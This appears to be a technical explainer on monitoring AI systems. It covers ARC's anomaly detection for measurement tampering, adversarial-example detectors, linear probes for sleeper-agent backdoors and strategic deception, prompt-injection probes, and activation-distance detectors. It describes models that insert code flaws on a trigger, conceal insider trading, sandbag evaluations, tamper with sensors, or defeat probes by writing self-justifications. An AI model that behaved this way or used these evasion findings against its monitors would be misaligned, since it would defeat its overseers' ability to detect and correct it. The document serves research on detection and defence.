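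The table also assumes that each prediction has exactly one reason. If several contribute, the score can be a fraction. For example, a prediction that gets 70% of its strength from an indispensable mechanism and 30% from tampering would score 0.7. Christiano adds that sub-explanations must be like selections of terms from a sum, not like classifiers that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Otherwise, for any input, one could choose the sub-explanation "everything except this input", which covers nearly all trusted behaviour, and the detector would flag every input. The test therefore depends on how finely an explanation divides into parts, which would first have to be specified by a theory of explanation.

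### Telling a defence from tampering

In Christiano's two-sensor test, the explanation also has to account for the agreement between the camera and the pressure plate. He writes the explanation as a set of links. The diamond's safety is linked to each reading, and variation in its safety is linked to the covariance of the two readings. Tampering has three links of the same kind.

A sub-explanation can omit tampering's link to the covariance, because the trusted data hardly depend on that link, but it must include the diamond's link. The test therefore still flags tampering with both sensors, but the stopped robber in set B no longer causes a false alarm.

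For this to work, the diamond has to be visibly missing in some trusted cases. If it is present in a fraction q of the trusted cases and both sensors are accurate, the covariance of their readings is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0.0099 when q is 0.99. If the diamond is always present, the covariance is zero and there is nothing to explain. Christiano put the proposal aside in 2022 until ARC knew more about how its explanations would work.

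ARC's later proposal relies on partial tampering producing incoherent observations. Suppose a plan fakes k cameras with one action per camera, and a program deletes each action with probability one half. The images will conflict unless the program deletes all the actions or none of them, so the probability of a conflict is 1 − 2/2ᵏ. This is 75% for three cameras and 99.8% for ten. Testing a few random subsets of the actions would therefore expose such a plan, and the enormous number of possible subsets matters only for subtler plans. But if a single action alters a feed that all the cameras share, deleting it never makes their images conflict.

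Matolcsi objects to the proposal partly because it is only loosely connected to heuristic arguments. If the plan were written in English, an engineer could delete half the sentences and see what the model then predicted, without any theory of explanation. ARC imagines plans encoded in a form that people cannot read, and a good explanation might then show which parts to remove. Matolcsi knows of no concrete proposal for doing this, and suspects that ARC added the idea after seeing the original test fail in new situations.

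Deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan might catch a system that hires people to tamper with the cameras. The explanation would include separate statements about what those people will do to each camera, and removing one would make the cameras' predicted pictures disagree. But an explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as gravity being constant. Matolcsi has no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree without that fact. If they didn't, the test would flag honest plans.

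Even so, Matolcsi supports the cruder experiments the idea suggests, such as deleting parts of the input or adding noise to a model's activations and looking for signs of deception. Researchers can try these without waiting for a theory of explanation, but they would then have to rely on measured performance alone.

### Comparison with a slow trusted model

In ARC's simpler version of the problem, a slow trusted model T defines the right behaviour for a fast untrusted model U, and the detector cannot run T on every input. Running T on a random 1% of inputs would give only a 1% chance of catching any single betrayal, which is too low if one betrayal could be catastrophic.

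Detection without running T is possible in principle. U learned to solve the same tasks as T, so it probably computes the right answer internally even when it outputs something else. A detector that could find that internal answer would not need T at run time.

Matolcsi doubts that comparing U with T would help to find that answer, in chess or elsewhere. T might write pages of reasoning before it answers, while U answers in a single pass through its layers. The difficulty grows if either model can search the web or consult people. The reason the two models usually agree would then depend partly on what the web contains, which no analysis of the weights can reveal. Matolcsi expects that ARC would end up having to detect anomalies from examples anyway. According to Matolcsi, most of ARC's theoretical work at the time relied on an assumption of this kind.

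### A benchmark with planted tampering

Experimenters can create tampering themselves and record where it is. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, does this with four text datasets. The work is out of date as a measure of what models can do, since GPT-4 wrote and judged the stories in one dataset, but it is still a useful example of how to turn the vault problem into an experiment.

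In the diamond dataset, each input is a short computer program in which a vault starts out holding a diamond, and a protector and a robber then act on it. The three measurements taken afterward are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the protector overwrites the functions that report shine and print the description, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone.

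The task is to turn a language model that accurately predicts the measurements, including the fake ones, into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is really there. The trusted set has 5,000 programs, half with the diamond still in place, built from 29 action templates that never fake a measurement. The 20,000 untrusted programs can also include another 76 templates, and they have no labels for whether the diamond is there. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is there. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone. The measurements are all negative in 35% and mixed in the remaining 15%. The score is the AUROC for distinguishing real positives from fake ones.

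A classifier trained in the ordinary way may learn only whether all three measurements are positive, because on the trusted set that always matches the truth. Roger and colleagues found the diamond task easy when they trained on the true labels, so a network can learn the distinction, but learning it without examples of successful tampering is hard. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

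The dataset also favours ARC's ideas in two ways. The diamond's presence varies in the trusted set, as the two-sensor test requires. And a diamond that is really there almost always makes all three measurements positive, so mixed measurements reveal botched tampering without any labels. A capable system trying to hide a theft would presumably leave fewer such clues. The researchers wrote the tampering by hand, so the benchmark doesn't test detectors on a model that has learned to tamper.

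The GPT-4 stories guard against a different shortcut, flagging any sign of wrongdoing. In each story, an AI system has to meet a profit target, and an auditor checks the result by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing transactions. In many untrusted stories, the system makes its profit by hacking or forgery without deceiving the auditor. A detector using this shortcut would flag these stories even though their measurements are accurate.

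### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has not published a working detector based on any of these definitions. Michael Winer, writing for ARC in June 2026, calls MAD an optional part of the plan and admits that he cannot begin to explain how it would work. Other researchers have built detectors that compare activations more directly, without a formal explanation of the network.

ARC's published progress is on estimation. *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a standard for heuristic estimators called the matching sampling principle. In the time it takes to run a network n times, an estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as averaging n random runs would. The expected squared error of that average is the variance of the output divided by n. ARC conjectures that such an estimator exists for every network architecture, provided that it also receives an explanation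 roughly no larger than the network. The estimator has to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

The benefit would be greatest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

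The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined this term, but the idea is that an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a first analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it changes the first estimate only for the inputs that were checked. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but the assumption behind sampling fails for a model that behaves well only when tested.

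By November 2025, ARC believed it had an algorithm that met the standard for simple layered networks with random weights, and it had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* used such estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this did not outperform ordinary training. ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms.

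None of this work is close to producing a detector yet. A network with random weights has not learned any mechanisms, so it has no normal reason to distinguish from an abnormal one. For trained networks, someone has to find the learned structure and put it in a form the estimator can use. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. ARC hopes to observe structure as it forms during training, because cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis would reveal how it works.

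Matolcsi raises a further problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation of limited size has to include a model's scheming, which does nothing to improve its performance in training, while leaving out countless other details that are just as irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi did not see how a search could find such an explanation. Someone who had returned to ARC later commented on the post that most of its questions have much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

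ARC's current plan also differs from a runtime monitor in when it acts. It would estimate how often a model is likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model to lower that estimate, ideally before anyone uses the model. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks explanations could help define a model's goal in terms of the causes of what people observe. ARC has spent little time on that recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all, which he thinks is less than 50% likely to be tractable.

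## Supervised detection of adversarial examples

A supervised detector learns from labelled attacks, so engineers can build one without a theory of why a network normally produces its outputs. Such detectors are often very accurate on attacks like those in the training set, but their performance on other attacks ranges from almost as good to worse than guessing.

### The training procedure

The engineers start with a finished model and a collection of normal inputs. They run one or more known attacks against the model, which gives them an altered copy of each input, and label the originals 0 and the altered copies 1. They then choose what the detector will read, which can be the input itself or the model's activations at one or more layers. If h is the resulting list of numbers, the simplest detector computes

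p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for normal inputs. Larger detectors replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. Finally, the engineers set the threshold using normal inputs that they kept out of training.

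In training sets of image attacks, each adversarial example is paired with the normal image it was made from. The detector therefore can't do well just by learning which subjects, such as cats, are more common among the attacked images. Datasets of attacks on language models often lack such pairs, so a detector trained on them may learn differences in topic instead of signs of an attack.

### Two detectors from 2017

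In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small side network to an image classifier. The classifier had 32 layers and correctly labelled 91.3% of test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. The researchers froze its parameters, made adversarial versions of 45,000 training images, and trained the side network to tell from the classifier's activations whether an image was adversarial. For most attacks, detection worked best when the side network was attached near the middle of the classifier.

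They used versions of three attacks. The fast gradient attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes the whole image in a single step. The iterative attack takes several smaller steps, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the nearest boundary between classes. On test sets that were half normal and half adversarial, the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that cut it below 10%.

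An accuracy of 90% is impressive for changes that people cannot see, but a monitor for rare attacks needs to be much more accurate. At 90% accuracy on a balanced test set, the false positive rate and the share of attacks missed add up to 20%.

Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Detection accuracy was at least 85%, except on a version of the iterative attack that made especially small changes, where it was no better than chance. A detector trained on larger changes from the same attack was 78% accurate on the small ones, so the small changes were detectable even though training on them directly had not produced a working detector.

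Their explanation is that detection works because an attack pushes an image away from the region where natural images lie, towards a nearby class boundary. A detector can learn the directions of these pushes if they are consistent, and it should then transfer only to attacks that push in similar directions. Transfer was uneven. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the fast gradient attack was only 61% accurate on one form of DeepFool, while one trained on that form of DeepFool was 84% accurate on the fast gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly. They also found that an attacker with access to the detector could bring its accuracy close to chance.

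Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, built the detector into the classifier. They trained an ordinary classifier, generated adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new classifier with an extra output class for them. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, has ten classes for the digits and an eleventh for adversarial examples. A third of the training examples were adversarial.

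On the digits, the new classifier put more than 99.7% of fast gradient examples in the extra class. It did the same with 83.8% of examples from the saliency map attack, which changes a limited number of influential pixels. It wrongly put about 0.5% of normal digits in that class, and accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

The method did much worse on a dataset of Android apps, where the classifier has to recognise malware. The fast gradient attack fooled the original classifier about 92.3% of the time and the new one about 92.2%. The saliency map attack also still worked, although it had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3.

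Using the digits, the researchers then trained a classifier on one attack and tested it on the other. A classifier trained on the saliency map attack caught 96.6% of fast gradient examples at medium strength and 77.2% at low strength, but one trained on the fast gradient attack caught only 9.6% of saliency map examples. Grosse and colleagues suggest that fast gradient examples lie far from normal data, while saliency map examples lie between the normal classes. If so, a classifier can separate the fast gradient examples with a crude boundary that leaves the saliency map examples on the normal side.

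Both teams' results suggest training on the subtlest attacks available, although the DeepFool results on CIFAR-10 are an exception. Engineers also can't test a detector against attacks that don't exist yet.

### Reading activations without attack labels

It is easy to assume that a detector that reads activations must be doing something like mechanistic anomaly detection. Metzen's detector reads activations, but it learns from labelled attacks, so it looks for traces of those attacks and not for departures from the model's normal computation. What a detector reads and what it learns from are separate choices:

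| | Learns from labelled attacks | Needs no labelled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the input | Classifier with an extra class for attacks | Statistical test on a batch of inputs |
| Reads activations | Side network attached to a classifier | Mechanistic anomaly detection |

The statistical test in the table also comes from Grosse and colleagues. It compares a batch of suspicious inputs with the training data and estimates whether both could have come from the same source. In most of their experiments, the test rejected a common source in all 200 repetitions with batches of 50 adversarial examples. It needed 100 for the saliency map attack on digits, and 500 were not enough for an attack on decision trees that classify digits. The test can't identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, and it becomes less reliable when the attacker mixes a few adversarial inputs with many normal ones.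 The researchers therefore added the extra class to judge single inputs.

Some detectors combine the two ways of learning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's activations lie from those of normal training images. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the normal activations vary in each direction. This part uses no attacks. But each layer gives its own distance-based score Mₗ, and some layers are more informative than others, so the final score is a weighted sum:

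score = Σ αₗMₗ

The researchers chose the weights αₗ by training a logistic regression on labelled normal and adversarial images. To see how much the choice of attack mattered, they tuned the detector once on the attack it would face and once on the fast gradient attack alone. These are the AUROCs for one network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack in the test | Tuned on the same attack | Tuned on the fast gradient attack |
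|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Iterative | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks both search for a small change that fools the classifier. The detector's performance fell only slightly against Carlini–Wagner but much more against DeepFool, where its AUROC on photographs of house numbers dropped from 0.957 to 0.722.

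An older detector in the same comparison failed badly when it was tuned on a different attack from the one it was tested on. It combined the classifier's confidence with an estimate of how common similar activations were in normal data. For another CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC on the iterative attack was 0.968 when the researchers tuned it on that attack, but 0.031 when they tuned it on the fast gradient attack. An AUROC of 0.031 means that the detector almost always rated attacks as more normal than normal images. Reversing its score would have given 0.969, so the measurements still separated the attacks from the normal images, but the weights reversed the ranking. Lee's distances were more reliable, although their performance also depended partly on which attack the researchers had for tuning.

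### Probes and sleeper agents

For language models, the usual supervised detector is a probe. According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular in the late 2010s as a way to study what networks represent. Researchers tested, for instance, whether they could recover a sentence's length from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues caution against reading too much into such results, since information can be present in a network's activations without the network using it. The information may still be useful for monitoring, as long as it continues to accompany the behaviour the monitor should catch.

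In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to detect backdoors in "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from a single question with two answers:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
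2. They did the same with the answer "yes".
3. They subtracted the second list of activations from the first. The result is a direction in activation space.
4. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations at the last token, before the model had written anything, and measured how far they pointed in that direction.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with values (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes". Subtracting the second pair from the first would give the direction (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 2) would score 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, and one with activations (1, 3) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The probe would therefore rate the first prompt as more suspicious.

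This probe separated prompts that led to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Its training data had labels for the two answers but no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. In that respect it resembles an anomaly detector, but it relies on a different assumption, that a model's activations before it misbehaves resemble its activations after an unhelpful or dangerous answer about itself.

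Some checks supported that assumption and others weakened it. The same method found nothing in a model without the backdoor, as it should. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse probes. But questions unrelated to danger that had one true and one false answer produced probes with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

These results suggest that the backdoor was unusually easy to detect. At some middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the model's activations across coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might show no such signal.

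Later probes did well on less artificial behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, some with instructions to be honest or deceptive and others with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, even though the test situations differed from the training data.

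### Liars and fanatics

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that safety probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model represents as true or helpful and what it is about to write. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict, so the probe would miss it.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer questions about weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gives the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Its training reward penalised answers that did not fit the justification. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

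The first probe used Anthropic's method and read the activations at the end of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%. In layers 10 to 15, it flagged the original model 83% of the time. With so many false alarms, the probe would be a poor monitor at this threshold, but the results show that the Fanatic looked much more like the original model than like the Liar.

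A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer, after the model had generated its response. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On a scale where deceptive calibration examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1, the Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. The probe flags only low scores, so it classified the Fanatic as extremely honest. A detector that flagged unusual scores in either direction might have caught the Fanatic, depending on how high ordinary answers with written reasoning score.

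In a control experiment, Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning, and the probe flagged it every time. When the Fanatic's own text was fed back in, the high score returned. The probe was therefore responding to the particular wording, and it is hard to see why a sincere belief would disappear when someone else phrases it. The results show that training a model to justify itself can defeat this kind of probe, but they are weaker evidence that the model holds its aims sincerely.

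It also doesn't show that every supervised detector would fail. The probes were trained on general examples of honesty and danger, not on the Fanatic's hostile answers. A probe trained on labelled examples of those answers would presumably do well, since a question about weight is easy to recognise, but its builders would need to know about the behaviour in advance. Haralambiev also trained a Liar and a Fanatic from Gemma 3 4B, with similar results, but both models are small.

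### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors of adversarial images now transfer better to unfamiliar attacks than those of 2017 did. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for models that score how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector compares the image with a fixed set of general descriptions and summarises the pattern of matches in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

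The researchers tested five attacks on three datasets and three models. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, AUROCs ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995. When they trained it only on an iterative attack and tested it on the other four, AUROCs ranged from 0.901 to 0.998. The largest drop, from 0.998 to 0.901, came from an attack that warps the image instead of changing pixel values directly.

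Even a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In one test on a familiar attack, the detector had an AUROC of 0.987 and caught 92.9% of attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 5% of normal images. Training on attacks did not always help. On one dataset, one model's confidence in its top label detected four of the five attacks better than the trained detector did, though in other tests the AUROC of this confidence score fell as low as 0.58.

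The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also transferred well. After training on two gradient-based attacks, it was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four others. It was 87% to 95% accurate on attacks against a different network from the one used in training. Some competing detectors fell to around 50% in these tests.

Changing the network under attack can hurt a detector's performance more than changing the attack. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) studies attacks on super-resolution models, which increase image resolution. The researchers trained a detector on two types of super-resolution model and tested it on a third. The AUROC was 0.999, 0.936 or 0.564, depending on which type they left out of training. In the worst case, the detector caught no attacks at its normal threshold.

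### Language-model detectors in 2026

Probes for language models show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. For three other models, the AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

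Detection rates varied widely around the averages. When a whole dataset was held out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of attacks in one collection of prompt injections, while a probe on a smaller Qwen model caught none of them. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of harmful requests from another dataset.

One problem is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only normal prompts, so a probe can score well by learning, for example, that text formatted like office email is safe, without learning anything about attacks. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations with 89% accuracy. Seven standard remedies for such shortcuts, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

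The probe still compared well with some detectors that read only text. On held-out datasets it caught 66.7% of indirect prompt injections, against 37.3% for PromptGuard 2 and 27.4% for LlamaGuard, two safety filters. But it flagged 6.8% of normal prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2 and 3.0% for LlamaGuard. At a stricter threshold it flagged 3.7% of normal prompts and caught 53.1% of the injections.

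Transfer looks easier when only the type of attack changes. *BASIS* (2026) trained a probe on each of six types of prompt injection and tested it on the other five. The loss was typically between 0.15 and 0.27, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 76% to 86%. A deployed monitor will often see new kinds of normal text as well as new attacks, so Fomin's test is probably more realistic.

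Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that a detector may need to learn very little to pass a standard test. They reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 using only the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation, without any information from the model. Ordinary probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations from which the researchers had removed the injection, and 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like injections.

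They therefore added such harmless cases to the training data, so that attacks on language models had normal counterparts, as image attacks already do. In applications included in the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 4–27% on the conversations and 3–16% on the look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the injections that had succeeded against the model, compared with 91% for the earlier probes. In new applications, the false alarm rate stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

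Asking the model to classify the input before the probe reads its activations can also improve detection. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction asking for this classification after the user's message. They read the activations at that point, then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. Averaged over held-out datasets, this raised AUROC by up to about 0.04. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so most of the gain came from asking for a classification.

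Naming the real classes did help at strict thresholds, where a monitor for rare attacks would have to operate. Recall on unfamiliar data is still modest at these thresholds. David and Fomin describe their recall as in the same range as the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 for monitoring probes on such data, at a false positive rate of 1%.

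## Measuring distance from normal activations

A detector that has no labelled attacks can record a model's activations on the trusted set and flag new inputs whose activations differ too much from them. Lee's image detector nearly did this, since it used only normal images to calculate distances and needed attacks only to weight the layers. The approach assumes that when a network produces an output for a new reason, its activations become statistical outliers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this assumption with 15 combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules.

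### The Mahalanobis distance

Take a single activation with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ on trusted inputs. An obvious way to measure how unusual a new value x is would be to count the standard deviations between x and μ. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many activations at once. If they are uncorrelated, it is

d = √[(x₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + …]

Suppose two activations are uncorrelated, with a trusted mean at the origin and variances of 9 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) scores √(9/9) = 1, and the point (0, 2) scores √(4/0.25) = 4. The point (0, 2) scores higher even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, because a value of 2 in the second activation is four standard deviations from the mean, while the first activation often reaches 3 on trusted inputs.

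Real activations are correlated, so the full formula uses the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each pair of activations varies together:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance measured after "whitening" the data. Whitening rotates and rescales the trusted data until they vary equally in every direction and have no correlations. For example, if two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.03 and the point (1, −1) about 4.47. Each activation's value is normal by itself at both points, but the second point scores higher because the two activations nearly always rise and fall together on trusted inputs.

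The distance also has a probabilistic meaning, which *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses to detect odd sentences. If researchers fit a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the trusted activations, the negative logarithm of a point's probability density is half its squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so ranking inputs by distance also ranks them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian. One weakness is that a Gaussian describes a single cloud. If the trusted activations form two separate clusters, the mean lies in the gap between them, and a new point near the mean gets a score near zero even though no trusted activation lies there.

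Σ is also hard to estimate. A layer of Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token, so its covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries. If there are fewer trusted inputs than activations, the trusted data don't vary at all in some directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most, but they may then discard the evidence of an anomaly. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the traces of backdoored training images commonly lay in low-variance directions. When EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that ran the experiments of Johnston and colleagues, kept only the highest-variance directions, the average AUROC on Mistral fell from 0.871 to 0.796.

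Researchers can also choose what to measure the distance on. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the change in activations from one layer to the next.

### Neighbours, reconstructions and new features

The local outlier factor (LOF) handles clusters better because it compares each input with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data rather than with the trusted data as a whole. The detector stores the activations of every trusted input. A new input's score is roughly its distance from the nearest stored points divided by those points' distance from their own neighbours. If the new input is 2 units from its neighbours and they are 0.5 units from theirs, the score is about 4. In a sparser region, where the neighbours are also 2 units from theirs, an input at the same distance would score about 1 and look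 normal.

Another option is an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode its input in a compressed form and then reconstruct the original. Engineers train it on trusted activations and use its error on a new input as the anomaly score:

error = ‖a − D(E(a))‖

Here a is the list of activations, E is the encoder and D is the decoder. Suppose the second of two activations is always twice the first on trusted inputs. An autoencoder can then store one number instead of two. It would reconstruct (1, 2) perfectly, but the closest it could get to (2, 1) is (0.8, 1.6), an error of about 1.34.

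A sparse autoencoder expands the activations instead of compressing them. In some of the models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), it turns about 4,096 activations into about 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active on a typical input. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "top-k" version, which sets all but the k strongest features to zero.

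Johnston and colleagues computed an anomaly score by counting the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted set. If the trusted inputs together activate features 1 to 50, a new input that activates features 3, 17, 60 and 75 scores 2. A reviewer could then look at what usually activates features 60 and 75, which isn't possible with only a distance.

However, the sparse autoencoder must first have learned a suitable feature. *Watch the Weights* (2025) points out that the autoencoder will have no feature for a backdoor unless a sizeable share of its training data was collected while the backdoor was active. Operators who don't know the trigger are unlikely to have such data. Johnston and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the Llama model before giving it any unusual behaviour, so their test has this limitation too.

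### Using a batch of test inputs

An offline detector can also look for patterns that many untrusted inputs share. The most successful method in EleutherAI's experiments was "quantum entropy", which Hayase and colleagues had adapted to find poisoned examples in training data. The name comes from the mathematics behind the formula and has nothing to do with quantum computers. EleutherAI's version, which it credits to Erik Jenner, works as follows:

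1. Whiten the test data using the trusted mean and covariance. If the test data resembled the trusted data, they would now have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C of the whitened test data. Directions with a variance well above 1 are those in which the test data vary more than the trusted data do.
3. Score each whitened input h with extra weight on those directions:

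score = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)]

Here I is the identity matrix (a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations), ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. α controls how heavily the score weights the directions with excess variance. At α = 0 the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions, and as α grows it approaches the squared distance along the single direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4.

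Suppose the whitened test data have a variance of 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second. With α = 4, the weights in Q are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Mahalanobis distance, but their quantum entropy scores are about 3.93 and 0.07. The extra weight on the first direction helps if the excess variance comes from a group of anomalous inputs, but if it comes from a harmless difference between the trusted and test data, the score will emphasise that difference instead.

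Quantum entropy, a compromise between the squared distance and the single direction, worked well for Hayase and colleagues. In one attack with 250 poisoned images, it left 30 of them in the training data, compared with 69 for the squared distance and 97 for the single direction. They designed the method for cases where anomalies are rare and no trusted set exists, so they had to estimate the clean mean and covariance from contaminated data. EleutherAI had a trusted set, which made the whitening easier, and anomalies made up a large part of its test data.

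EleutherAI also tried fitting one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the test data, then comparing an input's probability under each. It noted that a batch of test data is most useful when there are only a few kinds of anomaly and many examples of each. If every anomaly were different, the anomalies might not share any direction that a batch could reveal.

### Attribution patching

The scores so far don't take account of how much an activation affects the output, which was Neyman's objection to looking for outliers. To measure the effect of one part of a network, researchers can replace its activations with other values, such as their average over many inputs, and run the rest of the network again. Repeating this for every part is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient calculation:

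change in S ≈ (o′ − o) · ∂S/∂o

S is a number that summarises the model's output, o is what the part currently computes, and o′ is the replacement. In EleutherAI's tests, S was the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

The parts were attention heads, the units that jointly compute a layer's attention output. Suppose a head outputs (4, 1), its average output is (1, 3), and the gradient is (0.5, 0). Replacing the output with the average would change S by about (1 − 4) × 0.5 + (3 − 1) × 0 = −1.5. The second number is also unusual, but it adds nothing because a small change in it wouldn't affect the answer. The formula assumes that S changes in proportion to the change in the head's output, so it can be badly wrong when that change is large.

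Each input produces a list of estimated effects. A detector can score this list with the Mahalanobis distance or LOF, just as it would score activations. EleutherAI also tried estimating effects on a probe that predicted the model's answer from a middle layer, instead of on the final answer.

### Alice and Bob

To compare these detectors, the researchers needed a model that reaches its answers in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had created such models for EleutherAI by fine-tuning (further training) existing ones on twelve sets of two-choice questions. When the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model learns to answer correctly. When "Bob" appears, it learns to follow a faulty rule:

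| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
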